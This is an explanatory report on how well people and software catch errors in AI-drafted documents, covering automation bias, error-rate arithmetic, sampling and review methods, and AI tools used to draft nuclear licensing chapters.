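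### Do explanations help?

A common remedy is to have the AI system explain its answers, on the theory that a reviewer who sees the reasoning will notice when it is wrong. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, compared this with giving people the source text. They asked 162 crowdworkers to check facts that an AI system had apparently extracted from articles about endangered animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong.

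One group could read and search the whole article. Another saw the three passages that a search program ranked as most relevant to the answer. A third saw a language model's explanation of the answer. The table gives times for correct judgements only, and its last two columns are calculated from the accuracy and acceptance rates that Irons and colleagues report.

| What the person could see | Average time per answer | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected |
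|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 46 seconds | about 74% | about 9% |
| Three passages | 33 seconds | about 81% | about 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | about 40% | about 2% |

People who saw explanations worked fastest but missed more than half of the errors. They were as confident as the other groups, so an organisation could not have found the problem by asking them how sure they were. The difference between groups was greatest for lists and summaries, which make up much of a report.

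Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, because the explanations also stopped people from rejecting correct answers. A company that looked only at overall accuracy could easily choose the fastest method without noticing that its reviewers were missing more errors.

The experiment was a hard test for explanations because the researchers had instructed the model to justify every answer, even the wrong ones, although some of its explanations gave reasons against them anyway. They also told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. A system that actually looked for errors might have done better. Even so, people who saw explanations lowered the error rate from 30% among the answers they received to about 21% among those they accepted. With the whole article, the rate among accepted answers fell to about 11%.

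Spitzer and colleagues report a more favourable result. Radiologists who saw an AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation. The researchers say the reasoning helped doctors judge when the advice was wrong.

The researchers' figures only partly support this. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning, about as often as when it came with little or no explanation. GPT-4 was slightly more accurate when it reasoned step by step (80% against 75%). The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained when the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was right, but was not significant on the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong. GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists.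 The reasoning may have helped mainly by persuading doctors to accept correct advice, which is valuable in diagnosis but does not help a reviewer find the errors in a draft.

Other evidence is mostly discouraging. In a clinical study that Stein cites, systematically biased AI advice lowered doctors' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When explanations were added, the loss was 9.1 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement. According to *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), several studies have found that explanations make people agree with AI output whether or not it is correct. The paper also cites Fok and Weld's argument that explanations rarely help because they don't let people verify the answer.

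Links to sources have helped people tell correct AI output from incorrect output. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes a study in which explanations increased trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions, while clickable sources encouraged people to rely on correct suggestions and discouraged them from accepting incorrect ones. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that took readers to the steps of the analysis behind a claim. Compared with no explanation, these citations made correct claims seem more accurate and incorrect claims seem less accurate.

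The likely reason is that a source gives the reviewer something independent to compare with the draft, while an explanation is more AI output that may contain the same mistake. This supports linking statements to their sources, at least for finding false ones. However, the people who saw three passages rejected more correct answers than those with the whole article, perhaps because the passages did not always contain the evidence they needed. Reviewers should therefore be able to open the full source from the passage.

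### Do months of review time help?

Most of these experiments gave people seconds or minutes. A nuclear regulator may take months over a technical review and years over a licence. Stein argues that this longer timescale removes some causes of automation bias but introduces others.

The most obvious advantage is time to think. Stein is cautious about how much this helps because the experiments he cites concern risky choices, not document review. In one set, time pressure had little effect on choices involving only gains but affected those involving losses. Beck and colleagues found almost no relationship between time spent and accuracy until they adjusted for other factors, after which slower participants did better. Slower participants also raised more false alarms.

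Even with three months to review 10,000 pages, a reviewer has only about three minutes per page, assuming sixty eight-hour working days and no other duties. If software summarises the submission, the reviewer may read the summary closely and leave most of the evidence unread. Stein expects this to be tempting when submissions are dense, because reviewers can hardly absorb them in full and would be relieved to have a tool that appears to have covered everything.

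Nuclear review also has several layers. Staff do a preliminary analysis and a technical review, managers oversee the work, and new technical questions may get independent verification. Some cases go to public comment or to the commissioners who head the agency. These layers are separate chances to catch an error only if people go back to the evidence. If everyone works from the same AI summary, they may all miss a problem it leaves out.

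Written reasons are probably the strongest of the three protections. Reviewers who have to justify a conclusion must engage with the evidence, and others can later challenge what they wrote. But a language model can also draft the justification. Stein warns that a record that merely repeats AI-generated reasoning would still look like a review but would be less effective as one. A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring reviewers to write the reasons for their main conclusions themselves and cite the original submission.

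During a slow review, reviewers who see months of reliable output may also gradually stop sampling the underlying evidence. If software does the routine checks, staff may lose the skills they would need to notice its mistakes, and new staff may never learn those skills. This loss could be hard to notice because the agency would keep issuing decisions at least as fast as before. Stein recommends periodic exercises in which staff do a review by hand.

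Stein uses a military case to show how an organisation can drift into this. In 2003, the American Patriot missile system classified a British and an American aircraft as threats, and its operators shot them down, killing three people. A later analysis attributed this to unwarranted trust in the classification and to training that had not sufficiently stressed independent checks. The operators had far less time than a nuclear reviewer, so the case is weak evidence about what months of deliberation would do. It is better evidence that training and culture can turn human oversight into a formality.

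Direct evidence from regulators is scarce, so Stein's account of slow review contains plausible warnings rather than measurements. An agency could test these warnings by planting a few errors in the AI summaries its reviewers receive over a year and checking whether reviewers catch a smaller share of them as the year goes on. It would need a safeguard to remove any planted errors that reach a decision.

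## How much checking does a document need?

An organisation cannot judge from a catch rate alone whether a document is ready to submit. A reviewer who misses 30% of errors will usually leave none in a one-page letter but several in a long report. The European Commission and the FDA set no acceptable number of remaining errors, and the ICO asks each organisation to choose its own target. To choose sensibly, an organisation needs a rough estimate of how many errors its reviews miss.

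### Estimating the errors that remain

Suppose a document makes N separate claims, a fraction e of them are wrong, and the reviewer catches a fraction c of the wrong ones. The draft contains N × e errors on average, and the reviewer misses a fraction 1 − c of them. The expected number of residual errors is therefore:

N × e × (1 − c)

The chance that any one claim is wrong and the reviewer misses it is e(1 − c). If errors are independent of each other, the chance that the whole document has none left is:

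(1 − e(1 − c))^N

Suppose a report makes 500 claims, 2% of them are wrong, and a reviewer catches 70% of errors. On average, the draft contains 10 errors, the reviewer finds 7, and 3 remain. The chance that none remain is 0.994^500, or about 5%. The table shows results for the same report at other catch rates.

| Catch rate | Errors remaining on average | Chance that none remain |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | 4.3 | 1% |
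| 70% | 3 | 5% |
| 90% | 1 | 37% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.5% | 0.05 | 95% |

*Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites the 57% average from a literature review of software inspections, in which people read code and design documents to look for defects. To have a 95% chance of leaving no errors, the reviewer would need to catch about 99.5% of them, far more than people caught in any of the experiments on checking AI output. A company that promises an error-free report of this length after one ordinary review is therefore probably wrong.

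Better drafts help as much as better reviewers, because the result depends on e × (1 − c). If only 0.2% of the claims were wrong, the same reviewer would leave 0.3 errors on average, and the chance of leaving none would be 74%. But if the reviewer became less careful because errors were rare, and caught only 40% of them, that chance would fall to 55%.

An organisation has to measure e for its own tool and documents. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) shows how much work this takes. Two doctors checked each sentence of 450 notes that a language model had written from transcripts of medical consultations, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. They found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 sentences, or 1.47%. Of these, 84 could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

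The rate varied widely with the set-up. When the researchers had the model extract the facts from each transcript before writing the note, a step that might be expected to reduce errors, major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 across 25 notes. A measured error rate therefore applies only to the prompt and model that were tested.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts only claims in the draft, so it excludes omissions. Asgari and colleagues found 286 major omissions, more than three times the number of major hallucinations. A reviewer can apply the same arithmetic to omissions by letting N be the number of items the document must contain and e the share of them missing from the draft. The formula also excludes errors the reviewer introduces by changing correct statements.

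Errors also often share a cause. If a user gives the model an outdated table, every claim based on that table may be wrong. Grouping doesn't change the average number of errors, but it makes a clean document more likely. Suppose the errors in the invented report came in threes, and the reviewer caught or missed each group as a whole. The average would still be 3, but the chance of none would be about 37% instead of 5%.

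Some errors are much harder to find than others, which is a more serious problem. Tierney (1983) warned in *The hazards of optimal proofreading* that a model with one fixed catch rate can therefore be "extremely misleading". Such a model is most misleading when an organisation relies on repeated reviews. If every review independently caught 70% of the remaining errors, there would be a 98% chance that the invented report had no errors left after five reviews.

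Now suppose that half of the document's errors are easy and half are hard, and that a reviewer catches 95% of the easy errors and 45% of the hard ones. The first review still catches 70% on average, but nearly all the errors it misses are hard. Later reviews therefore catch a smaller share of the errors left, and after five reviews the chance that none remain is only about 78%. One review by a specialist who caught 95% of the easy errors and 90% of the hard ones would leave an average of 0.75 errors, compared with 1.5 after two ordinary reviews.

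### Checking a sample

For routine text, an organisation may only need to know that errors are rare, which it can learn by checking a random sample. If 299 randomly chosen claims are all correct, the organisation can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, because if 1% of claims were wrong, a sample of that size would contain no errors only about 5% of the time.

Finding no errors in a sample of 100 items gives only about 63% confidence that the error rate is below one in a hundred, according to Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended a quick rule for any sample size to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. After n cases without the event, the highest plausible rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3/n. If a reviewer checks 60 claims and finds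 no errors, the error rate could still plausibly be as high as 5%.

Sampling saves the most time when there is a large pool of similar text. The required sample of 299 claims is nearly the same for a pool of 50,000 as for 5,000, so a company could test the standard wording in a whole year's reports with one sample. A single document of 500 claims still requires a sample of about 225, so it may be simpler to read them all.

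A sample with no errors does not rule out a serious error elsewhere in the document. If one of 500 claims gives a dangerous dose, a random sample of 299 has a 40% chance of missing it. The reviewer would have to check 475 claims to have a 95% chance of including that one. Sampling therefore suits text where a few mistakes would only be embarrassing, but it is a poor way to check a dose, a main result or a legal citation.

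The checker also has to find every error in the sample. If the checker catches 70% of errors, finding none in 299 claims shows only that the error rate is below about 1.4%. Checkers should therefore open the source for every claim in the sample, even if nobody does so for the rest of the text.

A strict sampling rule also rejects a lot of good text. If the true error rate is 0.5%, well within the 1% target, a sample of 299 will contain at least one error 78% of the time. The company then has to take a larger sample or review the whole batch. Under a deadline, it will be tempted to correct the errors it found and call the sample clean, but a corrected sample is not evidence that the batch's error rate is below 1%.

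### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

Two people who review the same document separately can estimate how many errors neither of them found. *Probabilities in Proofreading* (Polya, 1976) describes the method for misprints in a book. If one reader finds A errors, the other finds B, and C errors appear on both lists, the estimated total number of errors is A × B / C.

Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 12, which suggests that they catch about half of all errors. The 10 errors the second reviewer found should then be about half the total, so the estimated total is 20. Together the reviewers found 16 different errors (12 + 10 − 6), which leaves about 4 that neither noticed.

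Biologists use the same calculation, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They mark the animals they catch one day and count how many marked ones are in the next day's catch.

The method assumes that one reviewer's chance of finding an error does not depend on whether the other found it. This is often untrue when some errors are harder to find than others. If the document also contained 10 wrong inferences that neither reviewer knew enough to recognise, their lists would still have 12 and 10 errors with 6 in common, and the estimate would still be 20. But the real total would be 30, and 14 errors would remain instead of 4. Two reviewers with the same training and blind spots will therefore tend to produce an estimate that is too low.

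If the reviewers compare notes while working, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will again be too low. If they divide the work, with one checking the numbers and the other the reasoning, their lists will have little in common and the formula will greatly overestimate the number of hidden errors. So the method only works with two complete reviews, in which both people look for everything and do not talk until they have finished.

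*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested several versions of the method on documents with a known number of defects. Software professionals at NASA had read specifications of 16 to 27 pages, each with 15 to 29 defects. The estimates were usually too low. With fewer than four readers, no version was accurate enough for the researchers to recommend. With three readers, even the best version's estimates were typically 27% below the true number.

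Most organisations cannot afford four independent reviewers, but a rough estimate may still help them decide whether to review a document again. In simulations of two-person code reviews, El-Emam and Laitenberger found that Chapman's version of the method, which corrects for small counts, led to better decisions than the usual practice of never repeating a review. In the example above, Chapman's version gives a total of 19.4 instead of 20.

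The estimate is usually too low, so a high estimate deserves more trust than a low one. If two reviewers working separately find mostly different errors, the document almost certainly needs more work. If their lists are nearly identical, they may have found almost everything, or only the easy errors.

### Spending review time where errors matter most

A company with limited review time can accept more errors in some sections to have fewer in others. Suppose 100 of the 500 claims in the invented report are about whether the drug works and the other 400 are routine. With a catch rate of 70% everywhere, 0.6 errors remain on average in the important part and 2.4 in the routine part. If the company moves reviewers' time to the important part, so that they catch 95% of errors there and only 50% elsewhere, an average of 0.1 errors remain in the important part and 4 in the routine part. The report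 has more errors in total, but the chance that the claims about the drug's effect are all correct rises from 55% to 90%.

In a talk summarised by AMWA Northern California, Kim recommended sorting documents by how much review they need. The ethics section of a clinical study report is mostly template text that requires little judgement, so a spot check may be enough. The clinical overview and the summary of clinical efficacy interpret the data, so they need a full review. Kim wanted clear criteria for choosing between the two. Without them, a reviewer who is short of time can decide that the remaining pages are low-risk.

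With this approach, some errors in the "low-risk" text will get through, and a few may matter. A standard ethics section can still contain the wrong committee name or approval date. It is therefore better to sort individual claims by risk where possible, and to check every name, date and number in the template text even if nobody rereads the wording.

Sorting by consequence also works better if the company knows where its tool makes mistakes. In the notes that Asgari and colleagues examined, major hallucinations were most common in the treatment plan, where they could do the most harm. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, a study of 100 hospital visits, suggests that different types of error may occur in different parts of a summary, so the section with the most invented facts may not have the most omissions.

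### Reviewing high-risk parts first

Reviewers may also do better if they start with the most important sections. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and Çalikli, 2022) tested the effect of file order on reviews of software code, which reviewers usually read alphabetically by file name. The study placed two types of defect in different files and varied the order of the files. For one type, the odds that a reviewer found the defect were 64% lower when its file came last instead of first. If reviewers found such a defect 70% of the time in the first file, they would find it about 46% of the time in the last. Order made no difference for the other type.

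Tiredness and deadlines probably affect people who read reports as well as people who read code. A clinical study report puts its safety results well after the description of the trial's methods, so someone who reads from the beginning has less energy by the time they reach the results. *Does Order Matter?* (2026), another study of code review, describes earlier findings that larger changes get less effective reviews. This suggests reviewing a long document in parts, in separate sessions.

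In *Human in the Middle*, Hullings and White describe such a procedure at the drug developer Formation Bio. The AI system produces its output in small parts, and experts check the most important ones first. For example, they check how a trial defines its main outcomes before checking the variables calculated from those definitions. An early correction prevents a series of later errors, and the system uses the reviewers' feedback in the next steps.

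This means the work has to wait for an expert at each step, which uses up some of the time AI saves. Reviewers who read the parts out of order may also miss contradictions between them, so somebody still has to read the assembled document. The experts also see the AI system's reasons for its output. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, people who saw only explanations did badly at catching errors, so the experts need the trial protocol as well. Hullings and White do not report how many errors the procedure catches.

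### Checklists, source links and a separate reviewer

Existing checklists for medical writing reflect the mistakes that people make. Kim recommended new ones for AI drafts, covering errors such as misread source data, wrong definitions of a trial's outcomes, and confident statements that the evidence does not support. A useful checklist gives the reviewer something specific to do, such as copying the definition of the main outcome from the protocol and comparing it with the draft. A vague item like "Check the outcomes" is easy to tick without doing anything.

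The checklist should also list what the document must contain, because reviewers are otherwise unlikely to notice omissions. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of an AI note-taking tool at the University of California, Davis, in which doctors rated 356 draft notes. They found omissions in 18% of the notes and hallucinations in 11.5%. These doctors had been at the appointments and knew what the patients had said, whereas the reviewer of a clinical study report has no such memory.

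Checklists take time to maintain, because a new model may make different mistakes. They can also narrow a reviewer's attention to the listed errors. Reviewers can limit this by leaving part of the review unscripted and adding any new kinds of error they find to the list.

Source traceability makes it faster to check every claim. At the speeds Irons and colleagues measured, checking 500 claims would take about 6.4 hours if reviewers had to search whole articles, or 4.6 hours if they were given selected passages. Claims in a clinical study report would take longer to check, but traceability might also save more time because the sources are so long. The company has to pay for a tool that produces the links and keeps them correct as the draft changes. As Kim warned, a person still has to judge whether the tool used the right source and whether the conclusion follows.

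An audit trail, which records where each statement came from and who changed or approved it, has a similar problem. According to Kim, a trail detailed enough to be useful can take as long to review as the document itself. Hullings and White want complete documentation of decisions, data reviewed and approvals, which could easily produce a trail that long. A reasonable compromise is for the software to store everything in case of a later investigation, and for reviewers to read and sign a record only for the high-risk claims.

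Kim also advised against having the same person draft and verify a document. A user who has spent an afternoon improving a draft has already accepted most of it and is unlikely to look for reasons to reject it. *Context Engineering* (2026), a practitioner's paper, gives an extreme example in which the AI tool that built a document found almost none of the document's false citations and arithmetic errors, while a separate tool found almost all of them. This is a single worked example, and its rates are rough.

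Besides the extra salary, a separate reviewer brings two problems. The reviewer has to learn what the user already knows about the data, and the reviewer and the user may each assume that the other has checked the sources, as Malaty and Mason did in the Chicago case. Kim's remedy was to define the handover explicitly. For instance, the user could list which sections AI wrote, which sources it had, and which claims nobody has checked yet.

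### Does light editing mean a good draft?

All these calculations need an error rate, which is expensive to measure. Some companies instead use post-edit distance, the proportion of the text that changes between the AI draft and the approved version. Software can calculate this for every document. The Medicine Maker calls it an emerging critical metric and states that minimal editing indicates a highly accurate first draft.

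That conclusion follows only if the reviewer corrected every error. As with a log of corrections, a figure of zero may mean that the draft had no errors or that nobody read it.

Even when the review is careful, the measure does not reflect how much each change matters. Viswanathan (2026), in *Measuring Quality in the Age of AI*, describes a draft that claimed a product had remained stable for 24 months, when the study had run for only 23. The correction changes one character out of 117, a post-edit distance of 0.85%. Viswanathan, who is head of engineering at Peer AI, a company that sells drafting software, accepts that the measure does not separate factual corrections from changes of style. She recommends tracking it over time alongside other measures.

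To make up for this, Viswanathan combines it with scores for accuracy, compliance, clarity, consistency and completeness in a single quality index. The wrong number of months lowers the accuracy score to 50 out of 100, but the index for the passage is still 82.25. If the reviewer had missed the error and scored accuracy at 100, the index would have been 94.75, so a worse review would have produced a better score. Good marks for style can also keep the average high despite a serious error, so a company that uses the index should report serious factual errors separately.

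In the trial at Davis, the amount of editing depended heavily on the doctor, even though all 31 used the same tool. According to Taylor and colleagues, some doctors changed an average of only 1.9% of the words in their notes, while others changed up to 69.3%. Ear, nose and throat specialists gave a perfect score to all 26 of the notes they rated, yet they typically changed about a third of the words in the 21 of their notes that had editing data. Much of their editing was therefore probably a matter of preference.

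Doctors left 14.9% of the notes unedited. They may still have read them, because they found nothing wrong with about two thirds of the notes they rated. But 5.3% of the rated notes contained an error that could have caused serious harm if nobody corrected it, so a doctor who never edits anything will eventually approve a note like this. Taylor and colleagues suggest monitoring how many notes doctors edit heavily and how many they leave untouched, as an early sign that they have become less vigilant.

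Recording what reviewers change is more informative than measuring only how much they change. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, a study of 200 appointments, found that clinicians mostly changed clinical facts, such as test orders (40% of cases), symptoms (30.3%) and prescriptions (27.3%). Changes to terminology (11.6%) and style (7.2%) were less common. A company that sorted its reviewers' edits this way could see whether a falling post-edit distance meant fewer factual corrections or just fewer wording changes.

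Fewer factual corrections could still mean either better drafts or worse reviews. To find out which, the company can have a second person check a random sample of approved documents against their sources, or test whether reviewers still catch errors deliberately added to drafts. If the second person finds almost nothing, the drafts have probably improved. If that person finds errors the reviewer should have caught, the light editing was a sign of careless review.

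## Can software do part of the review?

Computers can compare a number with its source much faster than people can, so organisations that draft documents with AI want to automate some of the checking too. Software does this well when it has something fixed to check against, such as a table or a list of required topics. It cannot determine by such a comparison whether the evidence is good enough or the list itself was complete. Nuclear licensing provides detailed examples of both kinds of question, because reactor developers have to submit thousands of pages in a prescribed format.

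### A licence chapter in one day

In March 2026 the US Department of Energy (2026) announced that an AI tool had drafted a 208-page licensing document in one day, a job that usually takes a team four to six weeks. The tool, Gordian, from the New York company Everstar, started from a safety analysis that experts had already written for a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor under the department's own rules. It converted the analysis into the form that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires for commercial reactors. According to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), the result was chapter 5 of an application.

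Gordian uses retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches the supplied documents for relevant passages, and a language model then writes from those passages and cites them. Experts also wrote "skill modules", which are instructions for each drafting step. These modules link the material to the NRC's rules, specify what each section needs, include self-checks and require the model to state only what it can cite.

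An expert then read the draft for accuracy, missing information, consistency, grammar and structure. The department's announcement praises the draft's "quality, rigor, and depth", but a spokesperson told Nuclear News that the expert found it to be what one would expect of a "Revision 0 document", meaning a first version. Everstar (2026) refers to "expert reviewers", but the other two accounts mention only one. None of the three accounts gives the number of errors found or the time the expert spent reading. The one day therefore covers only the drafting, while the four to six weeks may include some checking.

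The spokesperson did acknowledge that Gordian had trouble telling a parameter's safety limit from its operating range. Suppose a reactor normally runs at a coolant pressure of 60 to 65 bar and must never exceed 80. If a draft gives 65 bar as the safety limit, software that only checks whether the number appears in the source will approve it. To catch the error, the reviewer has to know what the number is for.

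Gordian also flagged missing and inconsistent information in the source documents. The spokesperson blamed the gaps in the draft on those documents, which were preliminary. That is a fair explanation, but a reviewer would need to know how many gaps Gordian missed before relying on its list, and the published accounts don't include that number.

Companies are adopting such software without waiting for these figures. In November 2026 the reactor developer NuScale Power (2026) announced that, after a pilot, it was expanding its use of Gordian, including in licensing and quality assurance. Its press release mentions efficiency gains but gives no error rates.

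### Errors in an earlier draft

*Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026) reports mistakes more openly. It describes a test at the Idaho National Laboratory, a government nuclear research centre, in which a Microsoft tool running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote one chapter of a safety analysis. The tool gave the containment building's maximum leak rate as 10,500 cubic centimetres per second, but the figure in the design document was 5,500 and no source contained the higher one. The tool also described an emergency core cooling system that the reactor does not have. The experts who read the chapter still estimated that the tool would halve the time needed to write the document.

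Newer models did better. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both gave the right leak rate in the section about the plant's major structures. This was a single section, scored by the researchers themselves, but it suggests that some of the errors came from the old model.

The Microsoft tool included AI agents to review the text, but the chapter that reached the experts still contained leftover instructions and fragments of the agents' conversation with each other. The software had cut some agents off before they finished, and a feature for validating the whole document did not work. Because of these faults, the test is weak evidence about automated review in general, but it is a good reason to ask what review an "AI-reviewed" draft actually received.

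### Checking sources, consistency and completeness

The same laboratory also built a drafting system with more thorough checks. In *From Data to Evidence*, Mandelli, Wang and O'Rear describe how they used it to draft a safety report for a small research reactor at Idaho State University from about 140 documents.

To make the text traceable, the system labels every passage, table and figure caption with its document, page and section. The model has to cite one of these labels for each factual claim. The software then scores how close each sentence is in meaning to the passages the model was given. If a sentence's best score is below 0.30, where 1 is a perfect match, the software flags it for a person to check. A second language model can also judge whether the evidence supports the flagged sentences.

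To check consistency, the software collects every value with a unit and looks for parameters whose values differ between sections. To check completeness, it uses the topics that NRC guidance requires in each section and, before drafting, warns the team about any for which it has found too little evidence. During drafting, the model must insert a marker wherever the evidence does not cover a required topic.

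The system drafted 53 sections in about 90 minutes. The model wrote 47, and the other six concerned systems that this reactor lacks. The draft had 201 gap markers in 28 sections, which showed the team what documents to look for. A human writer might have hidden the same gaps with smooth prose.

The software found three inconsistencies. The reactor's rated power differed between two chapters because one source gave a limit from before a licence amendment. Two figures for coolant flow came from different measurement conditions, so both may have been right. The third inconsistency concerned a property of the reactor core. People had to decide how to resolve each one, and they finished within a working day. The software compares values as text, so it would also report a conflict between "500 psi" and "3.45 MPa", which are the same pressure. Such false alarms only waste time, but a wrong value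 that appears identically in every chapter is more dangerous because the software would not flag it.

A review after the run found factual errors too. One section described the fuel as highly enriched uranium, but the reactor uses low-enriched uranium. Another left out the fuel's unusual composition, uranium oxide mixed into polyethylene. In both cases the search had returned general NRC guidance about other kinds of reactor. The paper's summary table counts four critical factual errors, but the text describes only these two.

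The false sentence about enrichment therefore probably had a source, so the software would have had little reason to flag it. The software could also have missed the omission of the fuel's composition, because a section can address the topic "fuel" and still leave out the most important fact about it.

The team changed the search instructions and redrafted nine sections, and the paper reports that no unsupported claims remained. Errors may still remain, since a claim can have support from the wrong document. Mandelli and colleagues want to make uncertainty visible so that reviewers can concentrate on the doubtful parts, and they do not claim to have eliminated errors. This is a sensible use of limited time if somebody still reads some of the unflagged text. Otherwise reviewers will make the errors of omission that Stein warns about.

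### Can an AI agent decide that a document is ready?

The Department of Energy plans a "reviewing agent" that would compare AI-written documents with NRC guidance and confirm that they are ready to submit. It is also developing a system to score confidence in Gordian's performance. Nuclear News describes another planned tool, for recording and resolving discrepancies.

An agent could do much of the routine work, such as checking for missing required sections, broken citations, undefined abbreviations and inconsistent numbers. But a document is ready only if its evidence will also persuade the NRC that the reactor is safe, and a complete set of sections does not establish that. An agent can give an opinion on whether the evidence is persuasive enough, and that opinion might be good, but somebody has to find out how often such opinions are right.

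The confidence grade has the same problem. Sinha Roy and colleagues note that no objective standard exists for judging AI-written nuclear documents, so the developers would have to create one, for example by comparing the grades with the errors that experts later find. Until then, a high grade might do little more than encourage a busy expert to sign.

The department still says that experts will validate the output. The agent's approval alone would not count as human review under the EU's test for published text.

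### Is writing the document part of the safety work?

In a 2025 report for the AI Now Institute, a think tank, nuclear safety specialist Sofia Guerra and the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, object to the whole approach. They argue that companies misunderstand what licensing is for. The people responsible for a reactor have to understand its risks, compare possible designs and explain why the chosen one is safe. The documents record that thinking, which the company may not have done if software writes them.

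Guerra and Khlaaf expect AI drafts to contain small errors with large consequences. In 404 Media's *Power Companies Are Using AI To Build Nuclear Power Plants*, Khlaaf says that one wrong character in a software version number could mislead engineers about how equipment will behave. Reviewers would struggle to find such errors in convincing text, partly because of automation bias. Guerra and Khlaaf conclude that a proper review would probably take longer than writing the document without AI.

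The developers have not answered the AI Now report directly. Microsoft declined to comment to 404 Media, and the reactor maker Westinghouse did not respond. They generally hold that a person remains in charge. Microsoft's slides for the NRC describe whole documents drafted by AI and "ready for human review and refinement". Some months before the report, Microsoft's Nelli Babayan said that a person could go through each section and edit it, by hand or with AI, according to OODA Loop's *Microsoft, Google and others seek to flip the nuclear-AI script*. Jackson Harter, a scientist at the Idaho laboratory, says in Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026) that AI gets the work "between 70 and 90%" of the way, and that the expert must examine it and is responsible.

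This reply deals with errors only if the human review works, and it barely addresses the argument about understanding. A better answer is that the argument applies to some uses more than others. In the Gordian demonstration, experts had already done the safety analysis, and the tool rearranged it for another regulator. That puts much less thinking at risk than typing "Please draft a full Environmental Review", one of the example prompts on Microsoft's slides. But the team that produced the Idaho chapter with Microsoft's tool was not made up of nuclear safety specialists. This makes the tool look impressive, but it is also what Guerra and Khlaaf worry about.

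The claim that review takes longer than writing is unproven. Guerra and Khlaaf support it with a study in which AI made experienced programmers 19% slower, but the study tested tools from early 2025 and did not involve nuclear documents. The Idaho experts estimated a 50% saving, which suggests the opposite, but they did so before anyone had turned the draft into a finished document. Guerra and Khlaaf also cite a NASA literature review from March 2025, which found no studies of how automation affects the people who supervise AI-written safety arguments. This lack of research weakens confident claims on both sides.

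Some of the small errors they fear are the easiest for software to catch. A program can check every version number against an official equipment list without getting tired. Software may also help reviewers notice omissions. Matthew Wald, an independent nuclear analyst, told 404 Media that an almost identical event had begun at an Ohio reactor before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, but the operators in Pennsylvania never heard about it. Software that searched other plants' records could alert reviewers to such a case.

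### What a proof checker settles

In mathematics, software can take over a much larger part of the review. In October 2026, Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI had posted 722 AI-written manuscripts that month and withdrawn three the next day over a sign error. About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026).

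Lean is a language in which people or AI systems can write both a mathematical statement and its proof. A small program, the proof checker, then tests whether every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. If one step fails, the checker rejects the proof, so a proof that depends on a wrong sign will not pass, however fluent the writing or reputable the author. But the checker can only test what somebody has written in Lean, and more than half of the manuscripts came without Lean code.

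Once a proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof, nobody has to reread its steps, even if there are millions of them. A person must still confirm that the formal statement says what the mathematician meant. Lean's ordinary subtraction on the natural numbers, for example, gives 3 − 5 = 0, because those numbers include no negatives. A theorem about the difference between two quantities may therefore be correct in Lean but mean something other than its English title. A definition may also accidentally describe objects that cannot exist, which makes almost any claim about them true but worthless. The reviewer must also look for extra assumptions added to make the proof work.

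The statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof, so the reviewer still has much less to read and can read it slowly.

Software can check the calculations in a reactor safety report, but it cannot check the whole report, because nobody has a complete formal definition of a safe reactor to check it against. The report's conclusions also depend on measurements, engineering judgement and assumptions about what could go wrong, so valid reasoning can start from a false premise.

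### Fixed references and judgements

For court filings and clinical reports, too, software can compare a draft with a fixed reference, but a person has to decide whether it was the right reference and whether matching it is enough.

| Question | What software can compare | What a person must still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Does the citation exist? | The citation and a database | Whether the source supports the point |
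| Do the numbers match? | The draft and the source table | Whether the table is current and the number means what the draft says |
| Do the sections agree? | Values across the document | Which value is right, or whether both are |
| Does the draft cover the required topics? | The draft and the official list | Whether it covers them well enough, and what the list leaves out |
| Is the proof valid? | Each step and the rules of logic | Whether the formal statement says what the author meant |

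Even the comparisons need some human preparation. Someone has to tell the software which version of a document is in force, as Mandelli and colleagues did by marking old safety reports as superseded. Someone also has to notice when the official list does not suit the case, such as when a new type of reactor has a hazard that the guidance does not cover.

AI systems can also answer the questions in the last column, and a strong model may sometimes do better than a tired reviewer. But there is no reference that can prove these answers right, so each one is a second opinion. Its value depends on whether it would be wrong in the same places as the first.

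### Would a second AI system catch the first one's errors?

Two AI systems can share errors because they were trained on much of the same text, including its mistakes, or because they work from the same outdated document. If the checker receives only the passages that the drafting system retrieved, it cannot detect that a better source exists. In the Idaho State case, a second model given the same guidance on other reactors might well have accepted the statement that the fuel was highly enriched.

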